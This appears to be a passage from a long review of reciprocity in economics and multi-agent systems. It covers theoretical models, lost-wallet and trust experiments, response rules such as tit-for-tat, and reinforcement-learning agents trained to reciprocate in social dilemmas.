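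Isoni and Sugden imagine a worker whose employer pays her more than the minimum wage. She reasons that he expected the higher wage to make her work harder and so raise his profit, and that if he acted out of self-interest, she can too. They find this attitude psychologically plausible, so they treat the paradox as a real result about people who reward only kindness, rather than a mistake in Rabin's model.

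Two other models have the same problem in Isoni and Sugden's game. In Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 model, a player's regard for another falls after bad conduct but doesn't rise after good conduct. The model could explain why B would resent an A that refused free help, but not why the second mover returns more after being trusted. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, sending has zero kindness because it leads to equal payoffs of 1.

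The result for Falk and Fischbacher's model depends on the payoffs. Isoni and Sugden chose equal payoffs to exclude any preference for equality. In the favour game with c = 2, B is still 4 units ahead of A after returning the favour, so A's help is kind even if A is sure of repayment. The students in Zurich gave an even split an average rating of about +29 when the divider could have chosen any division. If people see an equal outcome as mildly kind, a model fitted more closely to these ratings might also allow trust in Isoni and Sugden's game.

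Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid the paradox because their 2004 definition of efficiency does not depend on what the first mover expects. Holding is efficient because the second mover could have responded to sending by keeping, which would have left the first mover with −1. Isoni and Sugden argue that this definition has odd consequences in other games. They change the payoffs from keeping to (0.5, −0.5) in one game and (0.5, 0.5) in another. In both games, the second mover does best by returning, and sending benefits the first mover whether the second mover keeps or returns. Yet under the 2004 definition, sending is kind in the first game and has zero kindness in the second, even though the games differ only in the second mover's payoff from keeping, an option she has no reason to choose.

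Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger accepted the objection, and their revised filter assigns zero kindness to sending in both games. The underlying sensitivity remains, however. In the favour game at c = 0, whether help is kind still depends on B's unused option to reward Hold, under both the old and new definitions.

They reject the more general idea that an act can't be kind if the person doing it expects to benefit. They argue that a firm that pays high wages can be kind even if it expects to profit, and so can friends who treat us well partly because they want to stay friends. They also doubt that we should judge a deviation by the equilibrium beliefs. A firm that pays a low wage is evidently not exchanging high wages for high effort, so it may not have expected high effort in return. But in their model, help is kind only if it could have left the helper worse off. When c is zero or negative,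 A can't lose by helping, so its help has no kindness in the original favour game.

Isoni and Sugden's own solution is to separate reciprocal kindness from reciprocal cooperation, in which people do their part in a mutually beneficial practice provided that others do theirs. Expecting to gain is compatible with cooperation, because cooperation is meant to benefit both sides. This account explains why B might repay help when A was relying on B to do so. It gives B less reason to repay free help, since A wasn't relying on B. Isoni and Sugden describe sending as merely prudent when it benefits the first mover whatever the second mover does, and helping when c is negative fits that description.

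Woods and Servátka describe an experiment by Bruni, Corazzini and Stanca in which the first mover had 20 tokens and could send some of them to the second mover, who received three times as many. The second mover then had the same decision to make. Some first movers knew about this second stage and others didn't. Second movers gave more back when the first mover hadn't known that repayment was possible. Each token sent cost the first mover the same in both cases, so this is evidence that people give less credit for kindness that might have been an investment.

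### Changing the cost without changing the payoffs

Lowering c in the favour game also leaves A richer, which could affect B's choice for reasons unrelated to A's motives. Suppose B's utility is again m·y^θ, its own payoff times a fixed power of A's. The minimum θ at which B returns the favour rises from about 0.31 at c = 2 to about 0.38 at c = 0. A B with θ = 0.35 would therefore return the favour at c = 2 but not at c = 0, even though its utility does not depend on A's motives.

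An experimenter can avoid this problem by fixing the payoffs after Help and varying what A would have received from holding, as in the lost wallet game. The first mover can opt out, taking x units of money and leaving the second mover with nothing, or opt in, letting the second mover divide 20 units between them. The first mover is like someone who finds a wallet and can keep the cash or return the wallet to an owner who values it more. Returning it costs the finder x, but the owner's options are the same whatever x is.

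In their 2000 experiment, Dufwenberg and Gneezy used values of x from 4 to 16. If second movers reward sacrifice, they should give back more when x is higher. According to Woods and Servátka, that study and several later ones typically found that x had no effect. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model predicts this for any positive x, as long as x doesn't change what second movers think the first mover expected. That condition may well fail, because a first mover who gives up 16 units probably expects a large repayment. In this model, that expectation makes opting in less kind.

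### Experiments on self-serving generosity

Woods and Servátka extended the lost wallet game to a negative x, where x is the first mover's payoff from opting out. Each pair had $20 to divide. In one version, played by 40 pairs of students, opting out paid the first mover $4. In the other, played by 37 pairs, opting out cost the first mover $2 of the show-up fee, so the first mover was certain to gain by opting in. In this second version, opting in raised the first mover's maximum payoff by $22 and the second mover's by only $20, so it was self-serving by the definition in revealed altruism. Second movers decided how to divide the $20 before learning what the first mover had done.

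| | Opting out pays $4 | Opting out costs $2 |
|---|---|---|
| First movers who opted in | 31 of 40 (78%) | 35 of 37 (95%) |
| Average amount returned | $5.45 | $5.42 |
| First movers' rating of how generous opting in was (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 3.14 |
| Second movers' rating | 3.30 | 2.73 |

Participants rated opting in as less generous when it was self-serving, although the evidence is weak for second movers alone (p = 0.064). Second movers returned almost exactly the same amount whether or not opting in was self-serving (p = 0.992), but given the spread of the data, the true difference could be as much as about $1.60 in either direction.

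This is close to a direct test of the jump in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. When opting out costs $2, it is inefficient, so opting in has zero kindness and a second mover who cares only about money and reciprocity should keep all $20. When opting out pays $4, opting in is kind. The results show no sign of this change. In Falk and Fischbacher's model, opting in is kind in both versions, because a first mover who expects to get back about $5 of the $20 leaves the second mover well ahead. If expectations are the same in both versions, the model predicts equal returns, as the experiment found. Woods and Servátka write that every self-serving act counts as unkind in Falk and Fischbacher's model, but the definitions don't support this.

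The experiment is a weaker test of Levine's model. Opting in revealed little about the first mover, because almost everyone did it in the self-serving version and 78 percent did it at $4. If altruism is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the more altruistic people opt in, the second mover's estimate of the first mover's altruism would be about 0.23 at $4 and 0.05 at −$2. With λ = 1/2, the weight on the first mover's payoff would differ by only about 0.06, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

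A larger problem is that the second movers may not have been reciprocating. People with a fixed concern for others would also return the same amount in both versions. Ruling this out would have required a third group that received the $20 from the experimenters rather than through a first mover's choice. Without that group, we can't tell whether people repay free help as gratefully as costly help or are just as generous without any help.

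A second experiment, with 111 pairs, varied how much the first mover could gain from the second mover's response. The first mover could keep 10 points or let the second mover divide 10 tokens. The second mover earned 3 points for each token she kept, and the first mover earned either 2 or 6 points for each token she passed. At the 6-point rate, the first mover could earn up to 60 points by letting her divide the tokens, so that choice was self-serving. In a control version, chance set the rate at 2 or 6, and only the second mover learned it before deciding. The experiment could therefore compare second movers who faced the same rate but differed in whether the first mover had known it when choosing.

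At 2 points per token, second movers gave the first mover 27.0 percent of the total payoff when he knew the rate and 20.7 percent when chance set it (p = 0.245). At 6 points, they gave 40.4 percent when he knew the rate and 50.1 percent when chance set it (p = 0.142). Neither difference is statistically significant, but both are in the direction Woods and Servátka predicted. The second experiment had 32 second movers in each fixed version and 47 divided between the two outcomes of the chance version, which is too few to rule out a substantially weaker response to self-serving generosity.

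The control was necessary because the rate strongly affects these percentages. A second mover who passes 3 tokens gives the first mover 22 percent of the total at the low rate and 46 percent at the high rate. Comparing the two fixed versions directly would have made people seem more generous towards self-serving first movers. Woods and Servátka attribute the effect of the rate to a wish to maximise the total payoff, but much of it arises because passing the same number of tokens gives the first mover a larger share at the higher rate.

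The published version, *Nice to you, nicer to me* (2019), reports "some evidence" that people see self-serving acts as less generous, but finds no support for a weaker response to them. In the 2016 version, Woods and Servátka suggest that revealed altruism could drop condition (b), which excludes self-serving acts, and rank opportunity sets only by the second mover's maximum, though they say this would need more research. Free help would then count as more generous than holding, however much A gained from it. If two of A's choices gave B the same maximum, each would count as more generous than the other, so B's preferences would have to be identical after both. A could no longer raise B's regard by wasting its own units, but B also couldn't give A extra credit for a real sacrifice.

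### Suspicion of very generous offers

These models all assume that B knows the payoffs. In practice, an offer that seems too good may make the receiver suspect a hidden catch, which psychologists call a phantom cost. *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people were less likely to accept a cookie from a stranger who also offered them money to eat it. Later work found a similar effect when the offer came from a robot.

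In one study, 855 Americans imagined buying a used car worth about $30,000. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, and offered the car for either $29,900 or $5,000 without explaining the price. Some descriptions said the seller was free to set prices, and others said the manager controlled them. Participants said whether they would buy the car and rated their suspicions on scales from 1 to 7.

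The large discount made people more suspicious of both sellers, but the increase was smaller for the robot. Their belief that the seller had a hidden agenda rose by 1.34 points for the man and 0.56 for the robot, and their worries about the car rose by 1.53 and 0.88 points. Participants also rated the robot as much less self-interested than the man, at 2.77 on average compared with 5.28. They may have needed less explanation for its generosity because they didn't think it wanted anything for itself.

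Despite the suspicion, the odds of buying were 2.8 times as high with the large discount when the man made the offer, and 7.5 times as high when the robot did. Lebrun and colleagues conclude that the attraction of the price outweighed the suspicion, though suspicion may be easier to outweigh when no real money is at stake. Nobody could reward or punish the seller, so the study doesn't show whether suspicion also reduces reciprocity.

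Participants were also suspicious of the manager. They suspected the man's manager more when the man had no control over prices than when he set them himself. Whether the robot could set prices made no clear difference to how much they suspected its manager. If a scheduling program gives away its company's time, the receiver could likewise judge the company's motives as well as the program's.

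## Response rules for repeated interaction

An agent that interacts repeatedly with the same partner can reciprocate without estimating its partner's intentions. It can follow a response rule, which determines its next act from the past acts in its log. A designer might give such a rule to a selfish agent, because following it benefits the agent over many rounds, or to an agent that should return help even in the last round.

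### When conditional cooperation pays

In the repeated donation game, two agents each decide in every round whether to help the other. When one helps, the giver loses c and the receiver gains b, where b > c > 0. After each round, another follows with probability p. If there were only one round, selfish agents would never help, although each would gain b − c if both did.

The best-known response rule for this game is tit-for-tat. An agent that follows it helps in the first round and then copies what its partner did in the previous round. The rule became famous around 1980, when it won two computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

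Suppose B plays tit-for-tat. B's next act depends only on A's current one, so A can consider each round separately. Refusing to help saves A c now. If there is another round, the refusal also costs A the b units that B would have given it, so the expected loss is pb. A selfish A therefore does at least as well by helping when pb ≥ c, or

p ≥ c/b.

If helping takes 2 units from the helper and gives the other agent 5, as in the favour game, p must be at least 0.4. When this condition holds, two agents playing tit-for-tat are in equilibrium. The condition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if B refuses in every round whatever A does, A does best by refusing too.

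At c = 0 the condition becomes p ≥ 0, which always holds, even if the agents are certain never to meet again. A then has no selfish reason to refuse. A log in which both agents always give free help is no evidence of reciprocity, because selfish agents, altruists and reciprocal agents could all produce it. Refusals are more informative. If A withholds free help in the final round only from partners that have refused to help it, the most likely explanation is a reciprocal preference or a rule that imitates one, because A saves nothing by refusing and there is no later round to influence.

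### Mistakes and forgiveness

Tit-for-tat works badly when mistakes occur. Suppose both agents play it and a network fault stops A's help from arriving in one round. B refuses in the next round, while A, having received help, helps again. Then A copies B's refusal while B copies A's help, and the two keep alternating until another error occurs. Each agent gains b in one round and loses c in the next, so it averages (b − c)/2 per round. With b = 5 and c = 2, that is 1.5 units instead of 3.

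Another mistake may restore cooperation, but it may also lead both agents to refuse. If every act has the same small chance of going wrong, the four combinations of help and refusal are equally common in the long run. The agents then help only half the time, however rare mistakes are. A lower error rate makes the good and bad spells longer but doesn't change the share of time spent in each.

Generous tit-for-tat reduces this problem by forgiving some refusals. An agent using it always returns help, and after a refusal it still helps with probability g. If g is 1/3, a mistake leads to two further refusals on average before cooperation resumes. But forgiveness weakens the deterrent, because a refusal now loses A the next round's help with probability p(1 − g) instead of p. A does at least as well by helping when p(1 − g) ≥ c/b. With b = 5, c = 2 and p = 0.9, B can forgive up to about 56 percent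 of refusals before a selfish A would do better by never helping. When c is zero, g can be as high as 1, which means B helps unconditionally.

### Acts as weighted averages

Tit-for-tat treats help as all or nothing, but a scheduling program can give any amount of time. In *Towards Decision Support in Reciprocation*, Polevoy, de Weerdt and Jonker (2018) model agents whose acts can take any numerical value. Positive values stand for acts that benefit the receiver, zero for doing nothing and negative values for harm. In file sharing, for example, sending a valid piece of a file has a positive value and sending a virus has a negative one. They assume that agents reciprocate and use the model to predict where the interaction will lead.

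Each agent i has a default level k, which it uses for its first act. Polevoy and colleagues call this level the agent's kindness, but it is a fixed trait and has nothing to do with beliefs about intentions. The agent also has two weights, r and r′, which add up to at most 1. Its next act towards agent j is the sum of three parts:

- (1 − r − r′) × its own default level or its own last act towards j
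- r × j's last act towards i
- r′ × the average of the last acts towards i by all the agents it interacts with

A "fixed" agent uses its default level in the first part, and a "floating" agent uses its own last act. With only two agents, r′ can be zero. If x(t) is A's act in round t and y(t) is B's, A's rule is then

- fixed: x(t) = (1 − r)k + r × y(t − 1)
- floating: x(t) = (1 − r) × x(t − 1) + r × y(t − 1)

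Suppose A has a default level of 2 and an r of 1/2, while B has a default level of 8 and an r of 1/4. Both act in every round.

| Round | Both fixed (A, B) | Both floating (A, B) | A fixed, B floating (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 8) | (2, 8) | (2, 8) |
| 1 | (5, 6.5) | (5, 6.5) | (5, 6.5) |
| 2 | (4.25, 7.25) | (5.75, 6.13) | (4.25, 6.13) |
| 3 | (4.63, 7.06) | (5.94, 6.03) | (4.06, 5.66) |
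| Limit | (4.57, 7.14) | (6, 6) | (2, 2) |

Polevoy and colleagues prove that the acts converge in all three cases, apart from extreme values of r. Two fixed agents settle at different levels, and the one with the higher default gives more. Two floating agents settle at the same level, which is closer to the default of the agent that responds less. That is why it is 6 here and not 5. When a fixed agent meets a floating one, both end up at the fixed agent's default, so a generous floating agent can end up giving as little as a stingy fixed partner. In the example, B gives A a total of 24 units more than it gets back as their acts converge.

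The acts also converge in larger networks under fairly mild conditions. If every agent is floating and all act at the same times, their acts reach a common level. An agent has more influence on this level if it has more neighbours and reciprocates less. If some agents are fixed, the floating agents' defaults have no effect on the final levels. Polevoy and colleagues found no general formula for networks whose fixed agents have different defaults, so they studied those networks with simulations.

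Tit-for-tat is the special case in which r is 1. Two such agents that start at 1 and 0 swap values forever, and the convergence results exclude this case. Even a small weight on the default level acts like forgiveness. If two fixed agents have the same default and an r of 0.9, the effect of a single mistake shrinks by a tenth every round. Floating agents never fully recover from a mistake. If the two floating agents in the table have settled at 6 and A gives nothing by mistake in one round, they settle at 4 instead.

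The model contains no payoffs, so it can't show whether an agent benefits from its own rule. Polevoy and colleagues suggest that future work should give the agents utility functions and let them choose their own weights before the interaction starts.

### Deviations, memory and trust

*Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (Pant and Yu, 2026) proposes a rule in which B responds to changes in A's conduct. "Coopetition" means cooperating and competing with the same partner, as a software platform and its developers do. Pant and Yu wrote mainly for engineers who model organisations, but they also recommend the rule for AI agents, including those built on language models.

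B's response to A combines four elements:

- **Baseline:** B subtracts the average of A's acts over the last k periods from A's current act, which gives a deviation x.
- **Bounded response:** B applies the function tanh(κx), which is close to κx for small deviations but always stays between −1 and 1. The limits prevent an extreme act from provoking an unlimited reaction.
- **Dependence:** B multiplies the result by a sensitivity ρ = ρ₀D^η, where D runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much B depends on A. A further factor of 1 + ωD gives dependence extra weight.
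- **Trust:** B multiplies the result by its trust in A, T, which also runs from 0 to 1.

The whole response is T(1 + ωD)ρ tanh(κx), times an overall weight that can be set to 1.

Suppose acts range from 0 to 1 and A has given 0.6 in each of the last five rounds. B's dependence on A is 0.5, its trust is 0.6, and κ, ρ₀, η and ω are all 1. The factors in front of tanh then multiply to 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

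| A's act | Deviation | tanh(κx) | B's response | B's trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.291 | +0.131 | 0.612 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.291 | −0.131 | 0.533 |

The two immediate responses are the same size, but trust falls by more than five times as much as it rises. Pant and Yu set the rate at which trust falls to three times the rate at which it grows, and dependence makes the fall larger. The bad act also damages A's reputation, which lowers the maximum trust A can regain, from 1 to 0.82. This damage fades by only 3 percent a round.

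How the response affects B's behaviour is less clear. Pant and Yu add the response to B's utility, but the response depends only on A's acts, so it changes B's utility by the same amount whatever B does and can't affect which act is best for B in that round. In a later simulation, they use a separate rule that adds 0.12 times the response to B's next act. Under that rule, B in the example would give about 0.016 more after the good act and 0.016 less after the bad one.

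Another problem with the moving average is that it rewards A for ending its own bad behaviour. After A gives 0.3 once, its five-round average falls to 0.54. When A goes back to giving 0.6, that is above the average, so for the next five rounds B responds positively to a level of giving that earned no response before.

Pant and Yu's worked example has the same problem. A platform scores 18 for stability in each of four quarters, drops to 8 for one quarter and then returns to 17. They write that the main developer's response initially stays negative after the platform recovers. But with a four-quarter average, tanh(κx) is about −1 for the bad quarter and then +0.91, +0.94 and +0.96 for the next three. The platform is punished almost maximally for one quarter and then rewarded almost maximally for three, although it is slightly less stable than before the lapse. Lower trust would reduce these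 rewards but wouldn't make them negative.

Multiplying by trust also weakens punishment. If B's trust in A is only 0.1, the bad act in the earlier example produces a response of −0.022 instead of −0.131. Pant and Yu explain the multiplier by saying that distrustful agents fear exploitation. Such fear is a reason to be cautious about returning favours, but it doesn't explain why B would react less to further harm from a partner it distrusts.

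### How Pant and Yu tested their model

Pant and Yu report simulating every combination of five values for each of six parameters, or 15,625 settings in total. They chose the targets and pass marks themselves.

| Target | Settings that met it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation emerges in a prisoner's dilemma | 97.5% | 85% |
| The response to a defection is negative | 100% | 95% |
| Cooperation recovers within 2k periods of one defection | 87.9% | 80% |
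| Highly dependent agents respond at least 1.5 times as strongly | 100% | 90% |
| Cooperation is highest when trust and reciprocity are both high | 100% | 90% |
| tanh(κx) stays between −1 and 1 | 100% | 100% |

Some of these targets test very little. The tanh function is negative for every negative deviation and stays between −1 and 1, so two of the perfect scores follow from the formula. The outcome of the dependent-agent comparison is also nearly guaranteed, because the sensitivity formula makes the highly dependent agent at least twice as sensitive at every listed value of η. The emergence of cooperation is a more useful test, since it occurred in only 44 percent of settings when base sensitivity and initial trust were both at their lowest.

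The main text and an appendix also give different parameter values for the same results, so it's unclear which values produced them. Even if this were clear, the simulations would show only that the equations mostly behave as intended. The simulations involved no people or working AI agents, and Pant and Yu acknowledge that they haven't tested whether anyone responds this way.

Pant and Yu also applied the model to relations between Apple and app developers from 2008 to 2024. The simulation covers 66 quarters in five phases, from the growth of the App Store through the conflict with Epic Games to a partial recovery. They estimated large developers' dependence on Apple at 0.88 and Apple's dependence on them at 0.66. For small developers, the figures were 0.92 and 0.71. They then scored the simulation on 12 indicators in each phase, leaving out those that didn't apply. It scored 43 of 51 points,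 or 84.3 percent, which was less than one point above the pass mark of 83 percent.

Pant and Yu built the model, chose its parameters, wrote the indicators and awarded the points themselves. They also entered the main turning points by hand. For example, they cut large developers' cooperation by 0.40 when the simulated crisis begins, to represent Epic's lawsuit. They then gave the model full marks for the timing of its phases. They don't report how well a model without reciprocity would have scored with the same shocks.

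The main score sheet gives no points for the size of the responses in the tension and crisis phases, because the simulated declines were too small, but the appendix explaining the scores gives half marks for the tension phase and full marks for the crisis. The simulation also replaces the average over the last k quarters with a slowly adjusting baseline, so even a convincing score would be weak evidence for the memory window. The case study illustrates how someone might apply the model but provides little independent evidence that the model is right.

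### Cost, steady conduct and intentions

None of these rules has a separate term for what an act cost the partner. Under tit-for-tat, B repays 5 free units the same way it repays 5 units that cost A 2 to provide. The weighted-average model uses only the value of the act. Pant and Yu's payoff function subtracts one unit from an agent's payoff for each unit of its act, but the response formula doesn't separate this cost from the benefit to the partner. A free favour has a value of zero if the act measures spending, while cost makes no difference if the act measures quality, as in their platform example. A partner could therefore get the same response by using spare capacity as by making a sacrifice.

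The rules differ more in how they treat steady good conduct. Tit-for-tat returns steady help in every round. Two fixed agents in Polevoy and colleagues' model also keep rewarding each other. In the example, A settles at giving 4.57, more than the 2 it would give on its own.

In Pant and Yu's model, an agent gets no reciprocal response for steady conduct once that conduct becomes the baseline. If A raises its help from 0.6 to 0.9 and keeps it there, the deviations over the next six rounds are 0.3, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12, 0.06 and 0. From then on, B's reciprocal response is the same as if A had always given 0.1. Trust doesn't correct this, because it stays constant when the deviation is zero. Pant and Yu also describe a fixed baseline, such as a service agreement that requires 95 percent uptime, and recommend it where there are explicit standards. B would then keep responding positively as long as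 A exceeded the standard. They prefer moving averages when conditions change, but acknowledge that the baseline can fall along with everyone's effort and so hide the decline.

None of the rules takes the other agent's intentions into account. A deliberate refusal and a failed network connection look the same in the log, so B responds to both in the same way. Forgiveness and averaging can limit the damage from accidental failures, but they also weaken B's response to deliberate harm.

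### Applying the axioms in every round

Axioms R and S concern one choice by a first mover and one response by a second mover. Applying them in every round of a longer interaction goes beyond what Cox and colleagues claim. In each round, B would need to know which options A had, including whether A had any choice. B's designer would also have to decide whether an opportunity set includes payoffs from later rounds, how long B's regard for A lasts, and how the status quo changes.

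If we treat B's response as a measure of its regard for A, Pant and Yu's rule conflicts with Axiom S, which requires B to be at least as well disposed towards an A that chose to uphold a generous arrangement as towards one that had no choice. If A has helped steadily for many rounds and freely chooses to help again, the deviation is zero, so B doesn't respond. If A has not been helping and a software fault gives B the same number of units, the deviation is positive, so B responds warmly.

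A rule for updating the status quo matters most, because it determines when a regular favour stops counting as an act of commission. Suppose the agents play the favour game with c = 2 in every round and, as in the lease example, B returns a favour after a generous act of commission but not after a generous act of omission. If the status quo is always "no help", B returns every favour. If the status quo is whatever A did in the previous round, B returns the first favour and then stops, because A's continued help upholds the status quo.

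Updating the status quo every round would also reward an A that helped only in alternate rounds. Each time A resumed helping, its help would depart from a status quo of no help, so B would reciprocate. A would break even overall, whereas an A that helped in every round would lose 2 units in each round after the first. A longer memory would only require A to pause for longer.

One remedy is to let the status quo rise when A helps regularly but not fall when A stops. Help after a pause would then only restore what B already expected, so A couldn't earn extra credit by pausing. But if A permanently lost the spare capacity it had been sharing, B would keep judging A against a level it could no longer reach. As with the lapsed lease, B would first need to check what A could still do.

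## Agents trained to reciprocate by reinforcement learning

Tit-for-tat can only be applied when each past action is already labelled as help or refusal, and often there are no such labels. For example, when a scheduling program moves a job to another machine, the move may free up time for its partner, take time away or make no difference, depending on what else is running. An agent therefore has to work out how much its partner's actions helped or hurt it before it can respond in kind.

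Researchers have tackled this problem with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more. Its policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each state of the environment. V(s) is the total future reward the agent expects from state s under the agents' current policies, and Q(s, a) is the total it expects if it first takes action a. The difference, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse the action is than what the agent usually does. If Q and V are defined using another agent's reward, the difference measures how much the action helps or hurts that agent.

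Most of the experiments use sequential social dilemmas. These are games with many steps in which selfish conduct pays each agent in the short run but leaves the group worse off. Three of them come up repeatedly:

- **Coins:** Two players move around a small board. Collecting any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2.
- **Cleanup:** Players earn points for apples, which grow only while a river is clean enough. Cleaning the river earns nothing.
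- **Harvest:** Apples regrow faster when other apples remain nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers.

### Fixed concern for the other agent

The simplest way to get cooperation is to give each agent a stake in the other's reward. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents to maximise

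u = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R₁ is the agent's own future reward, R₂ is its partner's and α is the weight on its own. When ρ is 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of ρ make equal rewards more attractive. The formula belongs to the same family of preferences that Cox and colleagues use to illustrate willingness to pay.

In a version of Cleanup where half of all cleaning attempts failed, agents with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 earned a combined 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish agents, 0.18 for agents that maximised their average reward, and 0.14 for inequality-averse agents. Both agents with α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 helped to clean in 9 of 10 training runs, whereas one agent did all the cleaning in every run when agents maximised their average reward. Agents with both preferences also did best in Harvest, but that result comes from a single random seed.

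With an α of 0.3, each agent gives more weight to its partner's reward than to its own, however the partner behaves. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their agents tended not to punish free riders. This did no harm in their experiments, because both agents in a pair always had the same preferences.

### Switching between two trained policies

A selfish partner can do a lot of damage to an agent that always cooperates. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, therefore gave their agent two policies. They trained one by rewarding both players for their combined score, and the other by rewarding each player only for its own. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and, at each step, calculates a debit for its partner:

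D = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, a*).

Here a is the partner's action and a* is the action the cooperative policy would have taken in its place. Q₂ is the partner's expected reward, assuming both players cooperate from the next step on. The agent estimates the debit by simulating the game forward from each action, and it adds up the debits over time. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again.

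The table shows average scores in Coins. "Grim" is a rule that switches permanently to the selfish policy as soon as the partner deviates from the cooperative policy.

| Agent's strategy | Score against itself | Score against a defector | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always defect | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
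| Switching | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Grim | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Only the switching agent made cooperation more profitable for its partner than defection. Grim performed almost exactly like constant defection because it compares actions instead of their value, so even a harmless detour on the way to a coin makes it defect. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained new selfish agents against fixed partners. These agents learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but to cooperate with the switching agent.

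The method needs access to both players' rewards during training, and a way to simulate the game during play. It also assumes there is essentially one way to cooperate. In Cleanup, the highest total reward might come from one player cleaning while the other harvests, so two players willing to cooperate could disagree about who does which.

Another weakness is that the debit measures the partner's gain rather than the agent's loss. When a partner takes the agent's coin, the partner gains 1 point and the agent loses 2, but the partner's debit is only about 1. A partner that gave up some of its own reward just to hurt the agent would have a negative debit, which could offset its later cheating.

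A successor, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), measures the agent's own loss instead. It assumes that an agent can't see its partner's rewards. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the partner's reward by swapping the two roles in its own Q-function. It adds this estimate to its own expected reward to get a cooperative policy, or subtracts it to get a hostile one.

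To decide when to switch, the agent compares the value it expects after its partner's action with the value it would have expected if the partner had followed the agent's own cooperative policy. The estimate of the partner's reward is the same in both values, so it cancels out, leaving only the agent's own loss. The agent adds up these losses but never lets the total fall below zero, so a partner can't build up credit for later.

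Morri and colleagues tested the agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that maximizes only its own reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two earned a combined 5.99 points out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for a pair of PPO agents. Without the switching, PPO exploited the cooperative agent, earning 3.7 points while the cooperative agent earned 0.7.

Switching was less useful in a small version of Cleanup, where the pair's combined reward was 16 with switching and 18 without it, compared with 14 for two PPO agents. The order of these results is uncertain because there were only five runs and they varied widely. But it makes sense that punishment would help less when the agents' main problem is dividing up the work. The method also requires both players to have the same actions and broadly the same incentives, or swapping their roles would be misleading. The printed training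 formula averages over the partner's policy, although Morri and colleagues say the method needs no access to it.

### Matching the other agent's niceness

With only two policies to choose from, an agent can't easily respond to small differences in conduct. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, instead trained "imitators" to match how well another agent treats them. The other agent, the "innovator", is an ordinary selfish learner. The niceness of its action is

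n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s and a are the innovator's state and action, but Q and V predict the imitator's reward. Adding up n over the episode, with less weight on older actions, gives the innovator's total niceness, N. The imitator scores its own conduct with the same function and receives an extra reward of

−(N(imitator) − N(innovator))².

The imitator's reward is highest when its total niceness equals the innovator's, so it loses reward for being either nicer or nastier than the innovator. The innovator learns that others will soon copy its bad behaviour.

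In Coins, this led to higher total scores than selfish learning, but not to the near-perfect cooperation of the switching agent. Eccles and colleagues suggest that gradual imitation gives the innovator a less clear signal than a sudden switch. Their method has the advantage of working in larger games. With one innovator and four imitators in Cleanup, the innovator periodically went to clean the river and the imitators joined in. In Harvest, selfish agents soon stripped the orchard, so on average they collected their apples only a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for an even pace. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples early in training, but later learned to harvest more sustainably.

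The innovators cooperated only because it increased their own reward. When Eccles and colleagues continued training copies of a cooperative innovator together in Cleanup, without imitators, the cleaning soon declined. The imitators' response had therefore sustained strategic reciprocity in an agent with no concern for others.

The niceness function is trained only on the innovator's behaviour, so its scores can be wrong for actions the innovator rarely takes. To limit this, training also penalises the imitator for straying too far from the innovator's policy. The penalty alone didn't produce cooperation, but without it the results varied more between runs. The method also can't handle games in which the players have different roles, because the same function has to score both players.

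### Rewarding an agent for returning influence

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, built an agent called a Reciprocator, which keeps an account of what each side has done for the other. The influence of agent i's action on agent j is

Q(j) given i's actual action − the average of Q(j) over the actions i might have taken,

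where Q(j) is j's expected reward and the average weights each action by how often i's policy chooses it. The Reciprocator uses this measure in both directions. At each step t it updates a balance,

B(t) = B(t − 1) + partner's influence on it − its influence on partner,

and receives an extra reward of

B(t − 1) × its influence on partner.

Suppose the balance is zero and the partner takes an action with an influence of +2.5. If the Reciprocator then raises the partner's expected reward by 1 unit more than usual, it earns an extra reward of 2.5 and the balance falls to 1.5. After an influence of −2.5, it would earn the same amount for making the partner 1 unit worse off.

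This is a reciprocal preference, in which the balance plays the role that w had in the favour game. Repaying a favour uses up the balance, which stops the agent from rewarding or punishing a single act forever. If the Reciprocator harms its partner, the balance rises, so further harm lowers its reward.

Zhou and colleagues first tested the Reciprocator in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where an average score of −1 means full cooperation and −2 means full defection. Two selfish learners scored −1.98 each. When a Reciprocator played a selfish learner, the Reciprocator scored −1.03 and the learner scored −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in published results for an earlier method that had to model its partner's learning. The results against selfish learners are better evidence that the method can change a partner's behaviour, because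 two Reciprocators both receive extra rewards and so are no longer playing quite the same game.

Zhou and colleagues had to choose the weight of the extra reward by hand, and the strength of reciprocity depends on the units of payoff, as it does in Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model. The agent also needs to see everyone's rewards. Coins is a fairly easy test of memory, because the current positions of players and coins often show what has just happened.

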